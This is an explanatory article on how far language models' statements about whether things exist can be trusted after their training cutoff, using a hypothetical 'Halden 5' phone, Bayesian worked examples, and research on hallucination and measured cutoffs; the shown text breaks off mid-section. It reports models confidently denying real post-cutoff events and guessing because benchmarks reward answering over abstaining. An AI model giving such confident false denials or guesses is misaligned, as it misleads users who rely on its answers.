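# How reliable are language models' statements about what exists after their training cutoff?

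## Training cutoffs and statements about what exists

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a large collection of writing that ends at some date, called the model's training cutoff. The collection doesn't contain facts from after that date, which are called post-cutoff facts. People often ask about them anyway, and models often answer with a flat yes or no. Anyone who uses a model to check whether a product, a software version or an event is real has to decide how much to trust that answer.

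Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2026. In October a manufacturer releases a new phone, the Halden 5, and in November a customer asks the model whether the Halden 5 has a headphone socket. The model, which has no web search, answers that there is no Halden 5, that the newest phone in the range is the Halden 4, and that the customer may be thinking of that one, all of which would have been right in June.

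### Why models outlive their data

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers could keep adjusting the weights as news comes in, but they rarely make major updates. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, a test for finding where a model's knowledge ends, give two reasons: retraining a large model is often impractical, and new material can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. So a model usually keeps its release-day weights until another model replaces it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a critique of studies that test models on predicting events, reports that the vast majority of providers follow this practice.

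A language model's knowledge is already out of date when the model is released. Anthropic (2026), in the model reports on its Transparency Hub, describes training on large datasets, then "substantial post-training" to make the model a useful assistant, then safety evaluations. According to Brave's *API glossary*, training, fine-tuning and safety testing take "months". Brave sells search results to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing this delay, but the developers' own dates confirm it.

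Anthropic's product pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* each give the model's training cutoff, its release date and a date before which the company will not retire it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud, gives the other two dates.

| Model | Vendor-stated cutoff | Released | Retirement no sooner than |
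|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 (Amazon's cloud) | 8 September 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2027 |

On the last day Claude Fable 5 is guaranteed to be available, its training cutoff will be more than sixteen months in the past. The gap between cutoff and release can also be long. Google's *gemini-3-pro-preview* page gives a cutoff of January 2025 for a model that Google last updated in November 2025. Newer releases have shorter gaps, though not short enough to help the Halden customer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models.

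A single date also makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Anthropic publishes two dates per model, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The two dates are the same for Claude Fable 5.1. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists its training data as running to July 2025. The training data therefore includes some text about the five months in between, but less than about earlier periods. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so any dataset contains relatively little about the last months it covers.

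Google DeepMind's official description of its model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which it does not list. The model may or may not know about a phone released in the summer of 2025.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when outputs may become unreliable. A published cutoff does not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later, and it can differ from the cutoff found by testing.

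### What the weights hold and what a model can look up

The cutoff limits only what the weights hold. A model can use later facts if they are in its prompt, the text from which it produces its answer. Usually, software around the model runs a web search and adds the results to the prompt. Even an old model can describe the Halden 5's headphone socket if the prompt includes a shop's page for the device.

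Search is optional, however. OpenAI lists it among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, and Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can disable it. Two apps built on the same model can therefore give opposite answers about the same phone, and the customer may not know whether either app is using search.

A search tool also has to run on the questions that need it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model answered from older and less protective US workplace standards, with no sign of doubt. It left out that the European Union had adopted 15 micrograms per decilitre as its biological limit in February 2024, about four months after the model's cutoff as estimated by the researchers' test. The question doesn't mention a date, so a user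 has little reason to suspect that the answer depends on one, and the researchers warn that systems with search can also fail to recognize such questions.

Developers can also write recent facts into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes such a notice from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026. According to the notice, Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The notice adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", meaning that the model's weights contain no information about the suspension.

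### Three kinds of statement

The model's reply, "the Halden 5 does not exist", was a statement about the world. The model could instead have made a statement about its own knowledge, "I have no record of a Halden 5", or about its cutoff, "my data end in June 2026". These statements need quite different evidence, though in casual use people treat them as versions of the same answer.

Without search, a model has evidence, at best, that it doesn't know of a phone, because its training text never mentioned the phone or mentioned it too rarely to leave a usable trace in the weights. Concluding that the phone does not exist also requires assuming that the text would have mentioned it if it existed. That assumption is fairly safe for a phone that a large company launched three years before the cutoff. It fails for a phone launched after the cutoff, because the text could not have reported the launch,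 and it is weak for an obscure product regardless of date. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short teaching video, describes a typical model's knowledge as solid on frequent, well-covered topics and thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche".

Researchers face the same difficulty when they treat something's absence from a body of text as evidence that it does not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models treat invented concepts as real, counts a generated concept as nonexistent if it does not appear in Dolma v1.7, a large web corpus whose text ends in 2023. A later web search flagged 4.6% of those concepts as existing, though removing them did not change the findings. These names were generated for a test, whereas a customer who asks about a phone has usually seen it somewhere, so the share of real things should be much higher among the unfamiliar names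 that real users type.

A model's statement about its training cutoff can also be wrong. The model has no log of its training to consult, and the cutoff it reports may not match its measured cutoff.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) relied on such reports to decide which news events to use. The researchers wanted a model to evaluate false claims about news events without prior knowledge of those claims. For each of 20 events, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when the event happened, whether it postdated the training cutoff, what specific facts the model could recall, and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The model classified eight events as post-cutoff, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and gave no facts and a confidence of 1 for each. The researchers excluded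 the other twelve, for which the model gave a confidence of 4.

They acknowledge that the check relies entirely on the model's own reports and never inspects the training data. One of the eight events, "Worldwide Protests and Civil Unrest", has no date in its name, so it is unclear what a model could mean by placing it after its cutoff. Still, they rightly asked only what the model could recall, and never treated a failure to recall the bridge's collapse as evidence that the bridge was still standing.

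Models in ordinary use do not reliably keep to that distinction. Users have reported that deployed systems denied real events, and the notice Willison quotes includes the instruction that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". The instruction doesn't show how often Claude would otherwise deny it, and Anthropic may also have wanted to prevent evasiveness about an awkward episode in its history. But the instruction comes directly after the explanation that the events happened after the period covered by the training data, which suggests that Anthropic thought Claude might flatly deny them.

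### Four cases, two errors and abstention

A model's denial that something exists is correct if the thing does not exist, but whether the training text could have settled the question depends on when the thing first appeared. If the thing does not exist, the relevant date is the one the question implies, as in "the phone that came out last month".

| | Dated before the cutoff | Dated after the cutoff |
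|---|---|---|
| **Exists** | The training text may cover it. A denial is false, and comes from thin coverage or poor recall. | The training text cannot report it. A denial is false. The Halden 5 belongs here. |
| **Does not exist** | A denial is right, and the silence of the training text gives it some support. An affirmation is false. | A denial is right, but the silence of the training text gives it no support. An affirmation is false. |

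A false denial is an answer that something real does not exist or did not happen. A false affirmation treats something that does not exist as real, even without saying so directly. For example, if there is no Halden 7, a model that lists its camera specifications has made a false affirmation. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. "I have no record of a Halden 5, and it may have come out after my training data ends" is an abstention, but it would be a denial if the second half were "so you must be mistaken".

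A language model usually cannot use recall to distinguish real things that appeared after its training cutoff, such as a new phone, from made-up ones, because neither appears in its training text. If it denies the existence of everything unfamiliar, it will correctly reject the made-up things but also reject every real new one.

A model can sometimes guess what exists after its cutoff, because manufacturers announce products early and many events follow a schedule. Pęzik and colleagues had to remove questions that could be answered this way from their test. They kept 1,713 of about 8,400 candidate questions that a model had drawn from news articles. The rejected questions included one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which anyone can answer without having seen that year's news. Similarly, a model with plenty of text about the Halden 1 to 4 can guess that there is a Halden 5, but the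 guess will be a false affirmation if the company skips a number.

Abstention avoids both errors, but models differ widely in how often they abstain. The prompt in that test told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On questions dated after the last sharp drop in its performance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined or evaded 99% of the time. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, did so 12.6% of the time and mostly gave wrong answers. A drawback of abstention is that models may also decline questions about periods they cover better. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions even for the period it covered best, before February 2023. All of these questions asked for details of news events, so the rates could differ for a plain question such as "is there a Halden 5?"

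Developers track the same trade-off. Anthropic tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often. Web search can make models decline more often. *PhantomBench* mentions that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain on nonexistent concepts, probably because the search returns no matches, but this is an informal observation, not a measured result.

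Many answers also include a stated confidence, which is the model's description of how certain it is, such as "95% sure", "4 out of 5" or "definitely not". A reader who can't check every answer might believe the confident denials and check only the hesitant ones, but this works only if the confident denials are right more often.

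## The probability argument: what a denial or an affirmation is worth

A model's denial that something exists is evidence against its existence only if the model denies unreal things more often than real ones. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief given new evidence, measures how strong that evidence is.

The rule is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 10% chance that the Halden 5 does not exist is odds of 1 to 9. When the model denies that the phone exists, those odds change as follows:

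odds after the denial = odds before the denial × P(deny | does not exist) / P(deny | exists)

P(deny | exists) is the probability that the model denies that something exists if it does exist. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio of the denial. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 20 multiplies them by 20.

### A worked example

The rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

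| The phone | Model denies | Model affirms | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Exists, released before the cutoff | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Exists, released after the cutoff | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the customer has seen an advertisement for the Halden 5 and thinks there is a 90% chance that it exists. If a real Halden 5 would have come out before the cutoff, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.05, or 17. It raises the odds that the phone doesn't exist from 1:9 to 17:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 65%. If a real Halden 5 would have come out after the cutoff, an identically worded denial has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.80, about 1.06, and raises the probability from 10% to just under 11%.

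The model rejects 85% of invented phones in both calculations. Only its denial rate for real phones differs, so a test that used only invented names would score the model at 85% on both sides of the cutoff and fail to detect that difference.

Often the customer doesn't know when the phone came out or what the model's cutoff is. The denial rate for real phones is then an average of 0.05 and 0.80, weighted by the chance that the Halden 5, if it is real, came out after the cutoff.

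| Chance that a real Halden 5 is post-cutoff | Denial rate if real | Likelihood ratio | Chance of no such phone, after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 17 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.125 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.425 | 2 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.725 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.06 | 11% |

If a real phone is equally likely to have been released before or after the cutoff, a denial implies an 18% chance that the phone doesn't exist. Averaging the ratios 17 and 1.06 would give about 9 and a 50% chance, but the correct method is to average the denial rates for real phones, and the rate is much higher for those released after the cutoff. This gives a ratio of about 2. Even if the model never denied a real pre-cutoff phone, the ratio would only rise to 2.1, so better recall of older products would add almost nothing to the value of a denial in this case.

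The customer also learns from the denial, mainly that the phone is probably new. Before the denial, the customer gave a 45% probability to a real Halden 5 released before the cutoff, 45% to a real one released after it, and 10% to there being no such phone. Afterwards, those probabilities are 5%, 77% and 18%.

### Affirmations, abstentions and asking again

For an affirmation, the ratio is P(affirm | exists) / P(affirm | does not exist). A more sceptical customer, who has heard of the Halden 5 only as a rumour, might put the odds that it exists at 1 to 9. With the same illustrative rates, an affirmation has a ratio of 18 for a pre-cutoff phone and 2 for a post-cutoff one. It would raise the customer's probability that the phone exists from 10% to 67% in the first case and to 18% in the second.

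If the phone's release date is equally likely to fall before or after the cutoff, the ratio for an affirmation is 10 and the chance that the phone exists is 53%. An affirmation therefore keeps about half its weight when the date is unknown, while a denial loses most of its weight. This is because the pre-cutoff and post-cutoff rates are now averaged in the numerator, where the high pre-cutoff rate dominates. The denominator is the rate at which the model affirms invented phones, so an affirmation is worth less when that rate is high. If the rate were 45% instead of 5%, the pre-cutoff ratio would drop from 18 to 2. Tests with invented names find that models differ a great deal on this rate.

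In this example, an abstention about a post-cutoff phone has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it leaves the customer's odds unchanged, as it should when the model has no information.

Asking a model again rarely helps. A second denial justifies multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio again only if its errors are independent of the first one's. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions, then drew three more answers to each. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. Sonnet 5 got eight wrong and repeated the error all three times on two of them. These numbers are small, and the study left out claims whose truth changes over time. Repetition should be a worse guide to whether a phone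 released after the cutoff exists, because every answer is affected by the same gap in the training text.

### When silence is evidence

A model that denies something exists because its training text doesn't mention it is making an argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks have listed this as a fallacy since John Locke. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare a textbook example, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", with an argument that people accept every day, "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. An argument of the same form can be strong when its content is different.

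Their account treats the search for side effects as a test with two properties. Sensitivity is the probability that a harmful drug shows a toxic effect, and selectivity is the probability that a harmless one shows none. The likelihood ratio of finding no toxic effect is selectivity divided by (1 − sensitivity), which exceeds 1 only if the two add up to more than 1.

The worked example fits this form if a denial counts as "finding nothing" and any other answer counts as a positive result. Selectivity is 0.85 throughout. Sensitivity is 0.95 for phones released before the cutoff and 0.20 for phones released after it, so the sum of the two falls from 1.80 to 1.05. If the sum were exactly 1, a denial would carry no information.

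People do weigh such arguments roughly as the account predicts. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate, from 0 to 10, how far short arguments on topics such as privatising public transport should convince a listener. Arguments for a negative conclusion averaged 4.27 and their positive counterparts 4.53. The source's reliability mattered far more, with arguments from an unreliable source averaging 3.21 and those from a reliable one 5.58. Judging arguments by their source is sensible with people, but a chatbot is a reliable source on 2023 and has no information about last month, and its answers about both look alike.

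In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines an everyday version of the inference, which he also discusses in "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now". A fan worried that a team will trade its star player can reasonably conclude from the lack of news that no trade has happened yet. Goldberg's friend used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. It had fallen, but the decline had received relatively little coverage.

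The fan's inference works only if journalists would report a trade, the report would reach the fan, and enough time has passed for it to arrive. A phone launch gets plenty of coverage, but if the launch comes after a model's cutoff, none of that coverage reaches the model. An obscure older product may predate the cutoff, but it got little coverage, as did the poverty figures.

In computer science, the closed-world assumption is the rule that anything a database doesn't list is false. A company can safely conclude that someone is not an employee if its staff table is complete and has no row for them. Hahn and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton: if the timetable for the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle doesn't mention Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. If that timetable expires in June and the railway adds a Hatfield stop in October, the timetable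 is still excellent evidence about June. Passengers can see the expiry date on its cover, whereas a language model usually gives no such date when it flatly denies that something exists.

Completeness also comes in degrees. The organiser of a staff picnic reports that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". If everyone else has replied, Smith is probably coming; if nobody has replied, the remark is little evidence either way. A model's lack of information about a phone released after its cutoff is like Smith's silence before the invitations have been sent. Some philosophers accept an argument from ignorance only if the claim, were it true, would be known to be true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* objects that some good arguments from ignorance don't meet this requirement. The Bayesian account doesn't need such an all-or-nothing rule, because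 it gives silence more weight as the information becomes more complete.

Database designers can declare some tables complete and leave the rest open. Similarly, a user can put a date in the question, such as "Had a Halden 5 come out by the end of 2025?" The training text covers that period well, so a "no" is informative about it, but not about October 2026.

### Objections to the example's numbers

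The denial rate of 0.80 for real post-cutoff phones assumes that the model has almost no evidence that they exist, but often it has some. Suppose that the sequence of Halden 1 to 4 halves that rate to 0.40. An invented Halden 5 fits the sequence just as well, so the denial rate for unreal successors also falls, perhaps to 0.45, and the ratio between the two rates is still only about 1.1. The sequence helps a model to reject a Halden 50, but not to distinguish a Halden 5 that shipped from one that the company cancelled. The customer can see the sequence too, and has probably already allowed for it in the original odds of 9 to 1.

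Announcements are better evidence. If the company told reporters in May about an October launch, the training text contains a fact about this particular phone that the customer may lack. Most invented products were never announced. If the model denied only 30% of real post-cutoff products of this kind and 85% of unreal ones, the ratio would be 2.8, which is enough to matter but far below 17. Launches are sometimes delayed, so an affirmation based on an announcement is still a forecast.

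Another objection is that odds of 9 to 1 are too low, since users have usually just seen the thing they ask about. At 99 to 1, even a pre-cutoff denial with a ratio of 17 leaves only a 15% chance that the thing doesn't exist. Things people have just seen are also disproportionately new, so they are more likely to date from after the cutoff, which lowers the ratio.

Other questions deserve a lower prior probability that the thing exists. A customer may be looking at a fraudulent listing, and a programmer may be asking about a software package that another chatbot made up. At even odds, a model's denial raises the probability of nonexistence to 94% if the question concerns the period before the cutoff, but only to 52% if it concerns the period after. A post-cutoff denial therefore barely changes the reader's estimate, whatever the prior.

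### Why pretrained models make things up

Models would do best to abstain when asked about a name from after their cutoff, but they often give a definite answer instead. Part of the reason lies in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a minimum rate at which a model fresh from this stage will hallucinate, meaning produce plausible falsehoods.

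Most of their assumptions make the model's task easier. The training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and each document holds at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and at which restaurant, and no rule predicts them. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

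The model is also calibrated in the sense that statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in the kind of text it learned from. This kind of calibration concerns what the model writes, and differs from the calibration of its stated confidence.

The proof depends on facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Statisticians use the share of such one-offs in a sample to estimate how much of any further sample will be new, a method called the Good-Turing estimate. If half the sandwich reports in the training text are one-offs, about half of future sandwich reports will be ones that the text lacks. A calibrated model must therefore devote about half of its own sandwich reports to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and nearly all of them are false. In the simplest version of the result, with a probability of at least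 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when falsehoods far outnumber facts and *n*, the number of training documents, is large. No general argument could raise the minimum much, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no more than the share of facts seen once. The formula allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which deliberately making a model concentrate its probability on well-learned facts reduced hallucination.

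The theorem applies to the Halden 5 only by analogy. It assumes a static world, but a phone released after the cutoff is a change in the world. It also exempts systematic facts, which follow from a rule the model can learn, and a version number is partly systematic. The main limitation is that the theorem explains false affirmations, which a model makes when it fills gaps with plausible statements. It has much less bearing on why a model would deny that a real phone exists.

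*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that receive questions and may abstain. It shows that a model's error rate when writing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid answers from invalid ones. For arbitrary facts, this gives the one-off rule again. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

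That rule sets no useful minimum error rate for a yes-or-no question like "is there a Halden 5?", because the minimum is reduced by 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the reduction is trivial. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the reduction is 2, which is larger than any error rate. A separate theorem in the same paper covers questions the model must answer by choosing from a set of options. When there are two options, the model errs at least as often as the best sorter of its kind would.

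Suppose that nothing in a model's weights distinguishes real post-cutoff names from invented ones, and that nine in ten of the names users ask about are real. A model that always answered yes would be wrong 10% of the time, the lowest rate any policy could achieve, while one that always answered no would be wrong 90% of the time. A model that must choose will therefore make some errors, but its ignorance doesn't require it to answer no.

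### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored works against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". However little a model knows, guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining, because a guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit. Developers choose between models and training methods partly on such scores.

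"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns zero, so answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Suppose a model says there is no Halden 5 and has a 70% chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, which has no deduction for wrong answers, the denial has an expected score of 0.7. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the denial has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, which is worse than abstaining.

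An experiment in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how the incentive could keep developers from adopting a remedy. The researchers put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of 2025, then added a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Both rates also fell for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four.

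When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the check, the models adjusted poorly to high penalties. All four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, which was worse than if they had abstained on every question.

This explanation has several limits. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain. Web search fills many gaps in a model's knowledge, but the incentive to guess returns when a search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty for wrong answers are closer to real use, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

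The causal claim is also only partly tested. A survey of benchmarks shows that they reward guessing, but not that this reward caused any particular model's behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the claim. In its experiments, models were rewarded for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So the reward does change how often a model abstains, at least on the mathematics problems tested.

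The scoring argument implies that a model will answer, but not that it will answer "no". The age of the tests may explain the "no". A test written before a model's cutoff can include invented names, for which "that does not exist" is the right answer, but it can't include products that appeared later. On such a test, saying that an unfamiliar thing doesn't exist is nearly always correct, and training towards a good score would reinforce the habit. Neither Kalai and Vempala nor the two later papers test this explanation.

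## Where knowledge ends and where models say it ends

In the worked example, a denial that the Halden 5 exists was strong evidence if a real Halden 5 would have come out before the model's cutoff, and almost no evidence otherwise. So the customer needs to know the cutoff date. The developer publishes a vendor-stated cutoff, and the model gives a self-reported cutoff when asked. Researchers can also find a measured cutoff, the date after which the model's accuracy on dated questions falls sharply. These dates differ by months for many models and by years for a few.

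### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) describe an early method that estimates a model's cutoff without asking it questions. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text, which is low for text that closely resembles the training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of results and averaged the rest. The model best matches Wikipedia from the month with the lowest average, which they call the effective cutoff.

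Three open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the Pile, a collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. As expected, all three best matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia. RedPajama, also an open model, best matched the version from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

The training data were public, so the researchers could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a 2023 crawl also picks up old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. The software that developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. Pythia provides a check, because its developers also trained a version on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed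 the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the resulting model matched an earlier date.

The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so it is mostly limited to open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five more open models. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, which builds the open Olmo models, Marone says the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify the results.

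A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still know about 2022. But where its training text holds several versions of a page, it tends to favour an old one, so it can give an outdated answer about a fact that has changed even when it has learned the update. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. On one group of absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the pre-reform answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. The paper warns that a test using plain questions would make most of the models that know about the reform look outdated, because they give the old answer by default.

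### Dating a model by the news it can recall

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, works on any model that can answer questions. The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story within each day. On average, ten outlets had covered each story they selected. After screening, they had 1,713 questions, or about seven a week. A representative question is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

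Another model scores each answer against a reference answer, giving 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. The researchers compared its scores with those of two people on 500 questions and found close agreement, with a kappa of 0.81 for one person and 0.83 for the other. Kappa is 0 when two scorers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

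An algorithm then searches the scores, in date order, for changepoints, the dates at which the average shifts. It cuts the timeline into stretches and describes each one by its mean score. Extra cuts always improve the fit, so the algorithm keeps a cut only if the improvement is larger than a fixed penalty. A single bad week doesn't produce a cut, but a lasting fall from 1.6 to 0.1 does. The researchers don't have to choose the number of cuts in advance.

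For xAI's Grok-4, the mean score is about 1.7 until November 2024. The algorithm detects one drop in that month and another in January 2025, and the share of questions the model declines or evades rises from 6.5% to 77%. The first drop matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. Grok-4 gives a cutoff about a year earlier, which the paper's text reports as November 2023 and its table as October 2023.

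These are the dates for Grok-4 and seven other models, with the share of questions each declined or evaded after its last drop:

| Model | Vendor-stated | Self-reported | Measured drops | Declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct or Nov 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
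| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 | 96% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | none | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, July 2024 | 91% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | none | Nov 2024 | Feb 2023, July 2024 | 83% |

Self-reported cutoffs can be earlier or later than measured ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gives a date two years before its measured cutoff, while Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives a date three months after its own. The two Mistral models have the same measured drops, but their self-reported cutoffs are eleven months apart, so whatever changed between the releases changed the date the model gives without extending its knowledge of the news.

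How a model answers individual questions can be a better guide to where its knowledge ends than the date it gives. Claude Sonnet 4 reports a cutoff of April 2024, but on Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard it scored 1.21 on questions from November 2024, about the same as on questions from 2021. If the reported date limited what the model would answer, that score should have been near zero.

A measured drop doesn't always mark the end of a batch of training data. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 may be where its initial training data ended, with selective updates afterwards. But in their results, 13 of 35 models, from nine developers, show a drop in that same month, and nine developers are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data then. Perhaps the questions became harder, or the web held less text about later events. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which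 the algorithm found no drop until June 2024, scored 1.61 for February 2023 and 1.11 for March. December 2024 is the more plausible cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, and it is only a month from Anthropic's date.

The September 2023 drop for GPT-OSS-120B is also hard to interpret. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as July 2024, so it may have some knowledge of the ten months in between. But it scored 0.31 on questions from April 2024 and 0.30 on questions from December 2024, well after that cutoff, so its low scores for early 2024 could be lucky guesses. Pęzik and colleagues found a similar level of luck in a Polish model that kept answering questions about the period after its cutoff and got full marks on 20 of 252 (7.9%).

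Some of those full marks may be marking errors. The automatic marker may accept as reasonable a model's statement that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although he died in March of that year. A test of false denials would have to count that statement as one.

### When a refusal hides knowledge

LLMLagBench gives a refusal the same low score as an answer that shows no knowledge of the event. If a developer trained a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, the model's score would therefore drop at that date even if its training data included later news.

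*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports a possible case of a model's knowledge extending past its official cutoff. The researchers asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was "no public record of a specific meeting". They then added a line to the system prompt saying that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date. The model correctly answered that the two men had met on 15 November in San Francisco.

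The researchers don't treat this as proof that the model had seen later news. Newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October 2023, so the model could have guessed the day. Whether or not it guessed, one line about the cutoff changed its answer from a false denial to a correct one, without any change to its weights. The paper mentions one way later facts can enter a model. The stated date may cover only pretraining, and the user feedback that developers collect afterwards can contain some news.

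The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff when testing forecasts, to be sure the outcomes aren't in the model's training data. The Halden customer needs a gap before that date instead, because a model's denial that something exists is strong evidence only for a period its training data covers well, and that period often ends before the stated cutoff.

### Measured cutoffs for newer models

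Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested 15 models, including six of the 2026 generation. For each month, Jia gave the model only the date and asked it 20 times to recall which way the market moved. Jia defined the measured cutoff as the last month in which the rate of recalled outcomes exceeded 10%. Three small models did no better than chance even on old months, so Jia gave them no cutoff.
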